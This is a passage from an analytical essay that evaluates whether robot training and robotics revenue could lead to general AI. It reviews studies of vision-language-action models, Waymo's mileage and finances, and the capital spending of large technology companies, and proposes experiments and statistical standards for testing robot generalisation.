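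VLM2VLA scored lower than Gemma 3 on nine of the twelve tests and higher on three. Its gain on charts is weak evidence that physical training improved another kind of thinking, because the version with rare symbols in place of digits learned from the same robot recordings and its chart score fell to 41.8. The difference between the two versions probably has more to do with how the training text represented numbers than with anything the model learned about carrots or plates. Gemini 2.5 also wrote much of the accompanying text, so VLM2VLA may have learned from another language model's descriptions.

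Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, tested knowledge without requiring a written answer. A simulated robot saw two pictures and had to put a cube on the correct one. The 1,720 questions covered subjects such as colours, emotions, clocks and celebrities, and each appeared twice, with the pictures swapped. The study compared seven vision-language-action models with nine vision-language models.

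The robot models did well with simple visual concepts but fell further behind their original networks on questions that required richer knowledge. Kachaev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the correct answer from the activity in each layer of the robot models. The classifiers did this best in the middle layers and less well in the upper ones, which are closer to the model's output. Some robots may therefore have kept the relevant knowledge but been unable to use it to choose a movement.

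### Attempts to prevent the damage

Driess and colleagues traced part of the problem to the new component that produces smooth movements. It begins with random weights, so its early errors are large, and ordinary training uses those errors to change the language network as well. In one example, a robot trained this way was told to clear away a spoon but picked up some rubbish instead.

Their solution, knowledge insulation, gives the two parts different training signals. The language network learns from web data and from the robot's actions, simplified into a sequence of symbols. The movement component learns to produce precise, continuous actions from the language network's internal activity, but its errors don't change that network. Robots trained with this method followed instructions better. The researchers did not test whether the network also got better at mathematics or other written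 reasoning.

Mixing web data with robot data is the most common remedy, but it doesn't always work. Hancock and colleagues found that π0.5, which was trained on both, scored 24.0 on the university-level questions and 2.7 on everyday scenes. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) notes that training a model to predict actions often conflicts with training it to reason about images, so a careless mixture can make it worse at both.

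Results also vary with the method. *ChatVLA-2* (2025) reports that its model could not keep all the knowledge from the original network, and describes the loss of many abilities during robot training as inevitable. *LangForce* (2026) is more optimistic. It claims that a training objective that forces the robot's actions to depend on its instructions preserves the model's general abilities remarkably well. Even if correct, this would show only that robot training need not reduce general reasoning.

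*Bridging Language and Action* (2023, since updated), a survey, describes a growing consensus that a model learning from robot data must also keep training on images and text to keep its abilities with them. There would be little reason to do this if robot data reliably improved those abilities. However, almost any narrow training can make a network forget other things, so the losses don't show that physical experience is especially poor training for other kinds of thinking. A network trained on physical and written data together from the beginning might behave differently.

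### Spatial reasoning and unrelated reasoning

Training models on the physical world can improve some kinds of reasoning. In 2025, NVIDIA trained its Cosmos-Reason1 models to answer questions about physical common sense and about what a robot or person should do next, and reported significant gains on tests of those same abilities. Google DeepMind similarly specialised Gemini Robotics-ER for questions about where objects are and how a robot might grasp them.

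These models learned largely by answering questions in words, so their results don't show what a robot would learn from moving objects. Their gains are also in subjects close to their training. Someone who studies how boxes fit into a van may get better at judging whether a sofa will fit through a door, but this is weak evidence that they will get better at contract law. Evidence for Claim 4 would have to show improvement in reasoning that has little to do with space or objects.

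Robot training doesn't reliably improve even spatial reasoning. VLM2VLA's score fell by 7.3 points on the everyday-scenes test, which includes many questions about where things are, and fell less on the university-level questions. The model's robot training covered only simple movements of one arm, so broader experience might have a different effect.

The most encouraging evidence for claim 4 comes from games. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on simple games such as Snake. A program could score the model's moves, much as a verifier scores a robot. The training contained no equations or worked solutions, yet the model improved at mathematics problems with images and at questions from several academic subjects.

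However, the model already knew some mathematics, and it reasoned in words while it played. The games may have taught it to use its existing knowledge more carefully. Shao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that such gains can be misleading. They gave random rewards to a related model that its developers had already specialised in mathematics. Its score on a mathematics test rose by about 21 percentage points, even though the rewards contained no information about which answers were right.

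Snake also involves no friction, weight or fragile objects, so the result from games is better evidence for the value of practice at checkable tasks than for the value of physical experience. Claim 4 would have much better support if a model that learned to handle real objects then improved more at written mathematics than a copy given the same amount of training on Snake.

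## The route through revenue and automated production

Robots could help produce general intelligence by generating revenue to fund it, even if learning to handle plates never improved a machine's algebra. The weak evidence for claim 4 doesn't count against this fifth claim, which depends on how much revenue robots can generate, whether anyone needs that revenue, and whether robots can eventually build more robots.

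### The revenue calculation

The forum commenter assumed that Americans drive 3 trillion miles a year, that driverless software handles half of them, and that its developers collect $0.25 a mile in licence fees:

1.5 trillion miles × $0.25 = $375 billion a year.

Including Europe would double this, and the commenter expected cars and other robots together to bring in trillions. The figure for total driving was realistic. The Federal Highway Administration's *Moving 12-Month Total Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2026) gives 3.34 trillion miles for the year to April 2026, which would raise the result to about $417 billion.

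Driverless cars still account for a tiny share of American driving. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo* (Chowdhry, 2026) gives a total of 170.7 million at the end of 2025. The increase of about 100 million miles is slightly inflated because only the later total includes Atlanta. Americans drove 1,643.6 billion miles in the same six months, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026), so Waymo's share was about 0.006%.

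When Waymo published the figures for 2025, it said it was driving over 4 million miles a week, or roughly 210 million a year. A fee of $0.25 a mile would bring in about $52 million a year. Reaching the commenter's total of 1.5 trillion miles would take about 7,000 times as much driving, or nearly 13 doublings. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company's mileage in California nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If all of Waymo's driving doubled every year, it would reach that total around 2039. Other operators would bring the date forward, but Waymo may not keep up that growth for that long.

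Waymo is already behind its own schedule. In February, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana predicted more than a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In October, FutureSearch (2026) forecast a median of 750,000 a week for the fourth quarter.

Waymo also earns fares instead of licence fees. The research firm Sacra estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026, or about $1.70 for every mile driven. That is nearly seven times the commenter's fee, but it also has to cover the cars, their upkeep and the miles they drive empty. In California, the cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider in the third quarter.

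Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of Other Bets, a division that also includes an internet provider and other businesses. According to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), the division had $372 million in revenue and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of that revenue came from Waymo, Waymo would bring in only about $1.5 billion a year at that rate.

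Safety doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This supports claim 1 for driving in selected cities, but it doesn't show that the cars could drive anywhere, because Waymo chose where they would drive.

The fee could be a bigger problem. The commenter expected several companies to succeed, and carmakers with several good systems to choose from could bargain it down. At $0.05 a mile, half of American driving would yield $75 billion a year in revenue, and the companies could spend only what remained after their costs on more ambitious research.

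### What developers have reused in other robots

The commenter's next step is for successful car companies to adapt their driving software to other machines. Some have begun, but they have mostly reused computers, perception software and development tools.

Tesla is the clearest case. At its AI Day in September 2022, the company showed a prototype of its humanoid robot, Optimus, which used a version of the computer from its cars. The robot also used the design of the cars' occupancy network, which estimates from camera images which parts of the surrounding space are filled, but engineers had to collect new data to train the robot's version. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, uses the chips it developed for its cars in its humanoid, Iron. Hotz's company, comma.ai, sells a small two-wheeled robot that runs openpilot, with a separate controller to keep it upright.

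These examples support the commenter's idea of shared components. They provide much less evidence about claim 2, because none of the companies appears to have published a test of whether a robot learns a household job faster when it starts from a network trained on driving. One reason to expect only modest gains is that a car has to avoid touching almost everything around it, while a kitchen arm has to touch things with the right force.

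Waymo has adapted technology in the opposite direction, from general to specialised. In February 2026, it announced a driving simulator based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. The most capable manipulation models discussed earlier, from Physical Intelligence and Generalist, didn't come from a driverless-car business either.

### The money came from elsewhere

Money for AI computing came from other businesses while driverless fleets were still small. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion, nearly twice the annual revenue in the commenter's example. The total includes things such as Amazon's warehouses, but most of the third quarter's spending went on chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of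 a Financial Times report.

The companies paid for most of this with cash from advertising, cloud computing, online shopping and software. A Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, compares their $496.7 billion of capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 with $498 billion of cash from operations. Alphabet had to raise more money because, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, it spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter but had only $42.3 billion of operating cash. It raised about $41 billion by selling notes and shares. Its capital spending for the quarter was roughly 140 times the quarterly revenue of Other Bets.

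Robotics is also receiving investment, whereas the commenter expected robots to supply it. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February. It took out its first loan, for $5 billion, in October (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*).

These figures don't rule out robots as one possible route, as the commenter suggested, but they do refute the stronger view that robots must come first because nothing else could pay for computing on this scale. An extra $375 billion a year would still be a lot of money, and it could matter more if other funding became scarce. That is possible, since Finance.ua reports that large technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after announcing quarterly results. But a fall in investment would also hurt Waymo, which depends on the same parent company and similar investors.

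General AI could instead come first and then make robots useful. A reader replying to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so a sufficiently intelligent machine should manage at least as well. The experienced operators who folded T-shirts with unfamiliar UR5e arms are a small example of people doing this. Current language models are much worse at it, as their attempts to control a simulated arm directly showed, so progress in reasoning may not quickly produce capable robots.

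### More robots, more data, better robots

Robots at work could also improve themselves indirectly. PYMNTS's *Physical AI May Be the Path to AGI, Experts Say* describes a feedback loop in which deployed robots produce data, the data improves the models, and better models make the robots more capable. If customers then buy more robots, the larger fleet will produce more data.

This loop doesn't necessarily speed up. If halving the failure rate takes about ten times the data, collecting it takes ten times as many robots or ten times as long. Fleet growth can sustain itself only if halving the failure rate makes customers want about ten times as many robots. At Sartor and Thompson's average rate for unseen tasks, demand would have to rise nearly ninetyfold.

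Most improvements won't raise demand that much, but some might. A warehouse may buy no robots while each one needs its own supervisor, then buy hundreds once one person can supervise fifty. The loop could therefore move in bursts, with long periods when extra data makes little commercial difference.

This route could also stall because the data is repetitive. A thousand robots that fold the same box produce a large dataset with little variety. Driving is more varied, but the most informative events are rare, so most recordings will show cars doing things they already do well. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have about one serious-injury crash every 4.8 million miles, which is more than its whole fleet drove in a week at the pace it reported.

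Because mistakes are costly, companies also restrict robots in the very situations where the robots need more practice. When Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways for more than two months in 2026, it lost a source of data about driverless freeway travel.

Hardware is another limit. Customers installed only about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, according to PYMNTS, and more than 80% were in China, where manufacturers can buy motors, sensors and precision gears from domestic suppliers. More robots won't help much if they have a poor sense of touch. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while two recent robot hands have 17 and 94 touch sensors, according to Inference Magazine. Recordings from such hands leave out much of what a person would feel when a wet glass begins to slip.

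Finally, robots still need human help. Waymo's staff helped its cars remotely 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. Hubbard found the same rate in the previous quarter, so the amount of help grew in proportion to the miles driven.

The need for remote help may be less serious than it sounds. At the same rate, 1.5 trillion miles a year, half of all American driving, would require about 7.4 billion interventions. If each took one minute, the work would take only about 60,000 full-time workers, although the company would need more at busy times. Remote help would be a much greater burden for a kitchen robot that got stuck every few minutes.

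### Robots that make robots

The commenter's loop ends with machines that produce all their own parts. Robots already do some of this work. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has used its robots to assemble other robots for decades, and PYMNTS reports that Tesla expects to deploy Optimus in its factories. But success at assembly doesn't imply success at the other stages of making a robot.

| Stage | What narrow machines can do | What is harder |
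|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Join known parts in known positions | Fit cables, seals and other flexible parts |
| Making parts | Cut and mould parts from digital instructions | Produce chips, magnets and precision gears, each with its own specialised equipment |
| Mining | Drive trucks along fixed routes on private land | Cope with changing ground and remote breakdowns |
| Repair | Replace standard modules | Diagnose unfamiliar faults and free damaged parts |
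| Design | Search through many shapes in simulation | Test durability and new materials |

Suppose making one robot takes 100 hours of human labour, from the mine to the finished machine, including 10 for assembly. If robots take over all the assembly, 90 hours remain, so the same workforce can make only 11% more robots. If robots take over 99 of the 100 hours, the same workforce can make 100 times as many. These numbers are invented, but they show why the last few jobs that need people matter so much.

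Repair is likely to be among those jobs. A robot that can fix any machine in a mine comes close to general physical competence, so this part of claim 5 may depend on claim 3. Engineers could make repair easier by building machines from standard modules and sending broken ones back to a factory. Narrower robots could then do more of the work, but this would require spare parts and transport.

Inference Magazine argues that better AI could reduce the number of prototypes needed to design robots but not eliminate them, because a simulation can't fully predict how a new touch sensor will hold up after a month of heavy use. A person or a robot still has to build the sensor and wear it out. This counts against the commenter's hope that "dumb" agents could simply design robots for the Moon or the nanoscale, where realistic tests would be even harder to arrange.

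Construction time limits growth even if robots do everything. If a complete set of mines, factories and robots could copy itself in one year, there would be about a thousand sets after ten years. If each copy took five years because of the time needed to open a mine or build a chip factory, there would be only four sets after ten years.

### Transformation without general intelligence

Cotra counted AI as transformative if it caused a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, which came from narrow machines. A power loom could only weave cloth, and steam engines needed people to build and tend them. Robots that drove most vehicles, grew most food and built most houses could change the world as much, even if each model did only one kind of work and people still handled the unusual cases. Removing most of the labour from a few large industries might be enough, even if robots didn't complete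 the whole production chain.

Such an economy could still lack a machine that can learn an unfamiliar job, follow a legal argument or plan a scientific study. General intelligence would also require a method for learning to solve problems that no robot or software module was built for, including problems without a ready-made verifier. Revenue can fund the search for that method and the computers to run it, but researchers would still have to find it.

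If general intelligence can be reached by training larger language models, robots would be one of several sources of funds and cheaper data centres. If it requires physical experience, the robots' recordings and practice would matter more than their profits, and the proposal would again depend on whether that experience improves other kinds of thinking.

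## Experiments that would separate plausible routes from speculation

A route to general intelligence counts as plausible here if every link in it names a process that could produce the next step, predicts something researchers can measure, and could be shown false by some possible result. A plausible route can still be wrong.

The forum proposal partly meets these conditions. It predicts that automating a new task will take hours, which researchers could test by timing the work. However, it doesn't describe how the last step, to true AGI, would happen or what result would count against it.

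The phrase "with enough data" creates a similar problem for the other claims. If a robot fails after 10,000 hours of training, a defender can always ask for 100,000. To be testable, each claim must state in advance how much data, computation and time it allows.

| Claim | Result if it holds | Result if it fails | Nearest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robots can master checkable tasks | With practice, failures fall below 1% in varied conditions | Failures level off at a rate no customer would accept | Dong and colleagues: 30 successes in 30 trials on each of eight short tasks |
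| 2. A shared predictive model carries skill between tasks | One world model for many tasks beats separate ones, given equal data and computation | Separate models do as well or better | π0.7: folding a shirt with arms absent from its laundry data, though the test didn't isolate prediction |
| 3. Enough shared skill becomes general physical competence | Success falls slowly as tasks become less like the training data, and new tasks need less and less data | Success collapses outside familiar kinds of task, and each new kind needs as much data as the last | Xiaomi-Robotics-1: 32% success at new combinations of simulated kitchen skills |
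| 4. That competence extends to other kinds of thinking | Robot training improves written reasoning more than an equal amount of other training does | Written reasoning stays the same or gets worse | Hancock and colleagues: general knowledge before and after robot training |

The fifth claim, about revenue, needs no laboratory experiment, because company accounts will test it.

### New tasks at a known distance from the training data

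Developers often call a task "unseen" because they collected no demonstrations of it, but the training data may still contain something very similar, as with π0.7's air fryer. A better experiment would measure how similar the task is to the training data before the robot first attempts it.

1. The developer freezes the model and lets an outside group search its training data.
2. The group chooses about 60 tasks, ranging from ordinary kitchen jobs to work such as plastering or changing a bicycle tyre.
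3. For each task, the group finds the closest training recordings. It measures distance separately for objects, movements, the order of steps and the surroundings, using software unrelated to the robot's own network.
4. The group publishes the distances, tests the robot and plots success against distance.

Suppose the robot succeeds 70% of the time on the tasks closest to its training, 60% on those at a middle distance and 50% on the furthest. That would be good evidence for claim 3. If the figures were 70%, 20% and 0%, the robot would mostly be adapting familiar tasks.

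Distance and difficulty could be hard to separate, because plastering is both unlike kitchen work and harder than most of it. Experienced operators should therefore attempt every task by remote control with the same robot. A task they also fail may be beyond the robot's hands and sensors, whatever its software has learned.

To check for near-duplicates, the group could also retrain a smaller copy of the model without the closest recordings.

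### The cost of the hundredth task

Luo Jianlan proposed counting the new data that robots need in each new shop. Researchers could do the same for tasks by teaching one system 100 tasks in succession and recording how much new data it needed to reach 95% success on each. The total should include demonstrations, practice and human corrections, since a team could otherwise appear to need less data by replacing one kind with another.

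Suppose the nth task takes 40/√n hours of data. The first task takes 40 hours, the tenth about 13 and the hundredth 4. All 100 tasks take about 740 hours, compared with 4,000 if each one took 40. If the hours per task stayed at 40, that would mean the robot was collecting separate narrow skills, and if they rose, that would mean its old skills were making new ones harder to learn.

The curve could also fall for the wrong reasons. Later tasks might happen to be easier, so several copies of the system should learn the same tasks in different random orders. The engineers might get better at collecting data, so they should occasionally train a fresh system on the current task alone. After the hundredth task, the robot should repeat the earlier ones to check that it hasn't forgotten them.

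A fall in the hours required per task across 50 kitchen tasks would support claim 2. If the requirement then jumped back to 40 hours for the first plastering task, that would be evidence against claim 3.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with simulated household tasks, offers a partial precedent. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes extending a system from the 50 tasks of the 2025 contest to the 100 of 2026. The system represents each task with a learned set of numbers. For most new tasks, the team set the initial numbers to a weighted average of those for similar old tasks.

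On the original 50 tasks, the system's score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.260 to 0.371, so learning 50 more tasks evidently didn't ruin the old skills. But the team also trained the system for longer, improved the model and fixed bugs, and every new task came with the same number of demonstrations, 200. The result therefore doesn't show whether later tasks needed less data.

### One world model or many

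Claim 2 is about prediction, so a test of it should change only the world model. Suppose researchers have 100 hours of recordings for each of ten tasks. They train one pooled model on all 1,000 hours and a separate model for each task, using a tenth of the pooled model's computation for each separate model. The robots then use the same planning method, such as V-JEPA 2's search, so that any difference in success comes from the predictions.

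The researchers also have to decide how large the models should be. If every model has 1 billion parameters, the ten separate models have ten times as many in total as the pooled one, so it would be convincing if the pooled model still performed better. If the pooled model performs better only when it has 10 billion parameters, its size may explain the result, since each task would then use a network ten times as large.

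As a further comparison, researchers could train one policy on the same 1,000 hours without teaching it to predict anything. If that policy gained just as much from pooling, useful knowledge would be transferring between tasks, but a predictive model would not be the cause.

An experiment in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* looks like evidence against pooling tasks. A single policy trained on all 100 BEHAVIOR tasks succeeded in 21.3% of attempts. Dividing the tasks into 17 groups and training a small set of additional weights for each group raised success to 26.9%.

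However, this extra training took about 6,400 hours of processor time, compared with 7,100 for the shared policy. It also used successful attempts by another team's system. The shared policy might have improved as much with the same extra training and data.

### Robot training with and without language

To test claim 4, researchers could train four kinds of network, using the same total computation for each. One would learn from text and robot recordings, one from text and a substitute, one from robot recordings and a substitute, and one from the substitute alone. Text and robot recordings would each take half of the computation whenever they are used.

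The choice of substitute matters because almost any real data would look useful compared with random noise. Simple games would be a tougher comparison, because they improved a model's mathematics in the study by Xie, Ma and colleagues.

The robot recordings should contain no speech or written instructions, or the networks trained without text would learn some language from them. All four kinds of network then receive the same brief training in a symbolic question format, since two of them can't process written questions. The test covers reasoning that doesn't involve space or objects, such as algebra and deducing conclusions from a set of rules.

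The scores below are invented. Each column gives one possible outcome, as the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Training | Main effect only | Interaction | No benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Robot only | 30 | 22 | 23 |
| Language only | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both | 68 | 70 | 57 |

The main effect of robot training is its average effect across networks with and without language. The interaction is how much larger its effect is when the network also has language:

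main effect = ½[(robot only − neither) + (both − language only)]

interaction = (both − language only) − (robot only − neither).

In the "main effect only" column, robot training adds 8 points whether or not the network has language, so the main effect is 8 and the interaction is 0. This outcome would best support claim 4. But language alone adds 38 points, so a developer who wanted better reasoning would use the computation for text first.

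In the "interaction" column, robot training adds nothing without language and 10 points with it. The interaction is the difference between these gains, 10 points. The main effect is their average, 5 points, which is misleading because neither kind of network gained 5 points. This result would make robot data valuable to companies that build language models, but it would be evidence against the idea that general reasoning can develop from physical skill alone.

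In the "no benefit" column, the effects are +1 and −3, which give a main effect of −1 and an interaction of −4, so Claim 4 would fail this test.

Two networks trained in the same way can end up with different scores, so the researchers should train several of each kind. If repeated training runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and there are three runs of each kind, the standard error is about 1.7 points for the main effect and 3.5 for the interaction, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. Asking more questions wouldn't solve this, because it would only measure the same few networks more precisely.

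A negative result would be informative only if the robot training had produced broad physical skill, which researchers would have to check separately. No robot yet has general physical competence, so for now the experiment could show only whether more limited skill helps.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

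Shorter perfect runs are much weaker evidence of reliability. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that after 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower end of the 95% interval for the success rate is 83.2%.

Comparing two systems also takes many trials. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each system is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes about 200 trials per system. *Physical AI* gives 356 trials per system for 60% and 70%, because results vary more when the success rate is closer to 50%.

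Many robot studies use far fewer trials. *RoboLab* (2026) uses ten per task and warns that this leaves a margin of error of about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which would reduce the margin to about 10 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) discusses an example in which two policies differ by 18 points after 20 trials each. There is more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy with the lower score is the better one.

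Researchers can save time by stopping once the answer is clear, but repeating an ordinary statistical test every few trials makes a false positive more likely. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents STEP, a method that corrects for repeated testing. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this kind of test to scores that give partial credit. *Physical AI* reports that one such test needed up to 32% fewer trials for the same accuracy.

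All these calculations assume independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, doesn't reset the scene between jobs, so a misplaced part can spoil several jobs in a row. It advises researchers to treat the whole run as one observation or to account for how jobs affect one another.

Repeated attempts at the same task are also connected. Suppose a robot makes 15 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the results within a task have a correlation of 0.3. For estimating average success across tasks, the 300 attempts contain about as much information as

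300 / (1 + 14 × 0.3) ≈ 58

independent trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes a similar point about unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts.

This especially affects the tests of claim 3. If researchers pick ten tasks at random from a large collection and the robot masters all ten, it could still fail at up to 26% of the collection. If it masters all of 60 randomly picked tasks, the limit falls to about 5%.

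The hundred-task experiment would need a lot of testing too. A robot would have to succeed 59 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 95%. Even a robot with a true success rate of 99% would do this only 55% of the time. One such test per task would take 5,900 trials, or about 300 hours at three minutes each.

Simulation makes large tests cheaper. Larchenko and colleagues ran ten attempts at each of 100 household tasks in about 20 hours on eight machines, for around $300.

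### What current benchmarks hold out

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its standard tests stay close to the training conditions, and many models score above 90%. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. High-scoring models performed drastically worse when objects moved or the task changed slightly.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested seven kinds of change separately. The model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 93.3% of the time with new backgrounds, 56.4% with new camera positions and 31.9% when the arm started in a different pose. These differences are a good reason to measure several kinds of distance from the training data rather than combine them into one number.

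Newer models do better but still have weak points. The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), which describes movements relative to the robot's current motion, reached 66.0% with new starting poses and 98.3% with new lighting. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports a fall from 98.0% to 75.0% on a group of tasks with different goals. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) raised success with new camera positions from 80.2% to 88.4% but gained only 0.3 points with new starting poses.

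Developers run these tests themselves. The changed versions mostly measure breadth within a skill, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of whether a robot could learn to plaster a wall.

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing claim 3. It provides training data for 300 simulated kitchen tasks and holds out 16 multi-step tasks from different activities. The best of the four models tested succeeded at 43.0% of single skills, 9.6% of multi-step tasks from the training data and 4.4% of the held-out tasks. Xiaomi's later result was much higher.

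The held-out tasks are new combinations of eight basic skills, such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. The robots had training data for all eight, and the kitchens in this experiment also came from the training set. Success would therefore show that a robot can recombine what it knows in a familiar kind of room, but not that it can acquire a new physical skill.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests longer jobs, and robots have improved quickly at them. According to its *Challenge Leaderboard*, the best system on the 2025 hidden tests completed 12.4% of its attempts. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* reports a best result of 48.2% for 2026, when the challenge had twice as many tasks and allowed less time for each.

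But BEHAVIOR holds out particular arrangements of a task, not whole tasks. Every task comes with 200 demonstrations, so the results are mainly evidence for claim 1. Teams test their own systems on public cases, and the organisers run only the top few entries on hidden ones.

The contest doesn't test reaction speed either. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules allow an average of one second of computing time per simulation step, and each step represents a thirtieth of a second. A robot could therefore have 30 times as long to compute as it would in a real kitchen.

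A high score also doesn't show where an ability came from. Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to control the robot in 14 tasks. Astra practised in the simulator and used human demonstrations, but its weights didn't change. It sent its chosen movements to a separate controller. It averaged 0.639 on the contest's partial-credit score, compared with 0.108 for the team's learned robot policy.

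The team chose these tasks because its policy was weak at them, so the gap would probably be smaller on typical tasks. Astra also ran about 17 times slower than real time. Still, a system like this could win a robot contest using knowledge it mostly acquired elsewhere, and such a win would not be evidence for claim 4.

Of these benchmarks, RoboArena has the most independent testing, and it uses real robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven universities. An evaluator sets up any scene and task, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and records a preference and a progress score for each. The study compared seven policies in 612 such sessions. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, making 4,284 attempts in total. The ranking from the paired comparisons was more accurate than one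 from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks.

Letting evaluators choose the tasks makes it harder for developers to prepare for them, but nobody controls how far those tasks are from the training data. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that the design makes it difficult to change one condition at a time. All seven policies ran on the same type of robot arm, so the study doesn't test transfer between bodies. A ranking can also be correct when every policy is unreliable, for example if one succeeds 20% of the time and another 10%.

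### Videos and company tests

A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task at least once, which refutes any claim that the task is impossible for a machine. It provides very little evidence of reliability. A robot that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts has an 89% chance of producing at least one success to film in ten attempts.

*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* shows how much selection can change a result. The team's system completed 40.9% of attempts in its own full tests. Picking the best result for each task from past tests of different versions raised the figure to 55.2%, and picking the best for each individual test case raised it to 79.5%. The team labels these higher figures cherry-picked, and the contest rules forbid submitting such results.

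Hidden tests can also change a ranking. In the 2025 contest, five teams had results on both public and hidden cases, and four of them had lower success rates on the hidden ones. The winner had the fourth-highest success rate on the public cases. Some of this was probably chance, but one team's success rate fell from 12.8% to 7.6%.

A team's own tests can be accurate. The system that scored 40.9% in its developers' tests scored 41.2% in the organisers' hidden tests, with a slightly different set-up. But outsiders usually can't tell a careful internal test from a selective one. A company can choose the tasks, starting positions, competing models and when to publish, and can leave out tasks that went badly.

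Several disclosures would make company results stronger evidence:

- the success rule, time limit and number of trials, written down before testing begins
- results and unedited video for every attempt, including failures
- every human correction, reset and period of remote control
- the amount of data collected for each task, and the closest recordings in the rest of the training data
- the other models and settings the team tried before choosing the one it reports

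Complete results would let outsiders calculate the uncertainty. For claim 3, information about the training data matters more, because even a thousand filmed successes could come from adapting a near-duplicate in that data.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their training data private, but an independent laboratory could search the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish only how close each test task was to its nearest match in the data. If the laboratory also chose the tasks and ran the frozen model, the company would no longer control the parts of the test that most affect the result.
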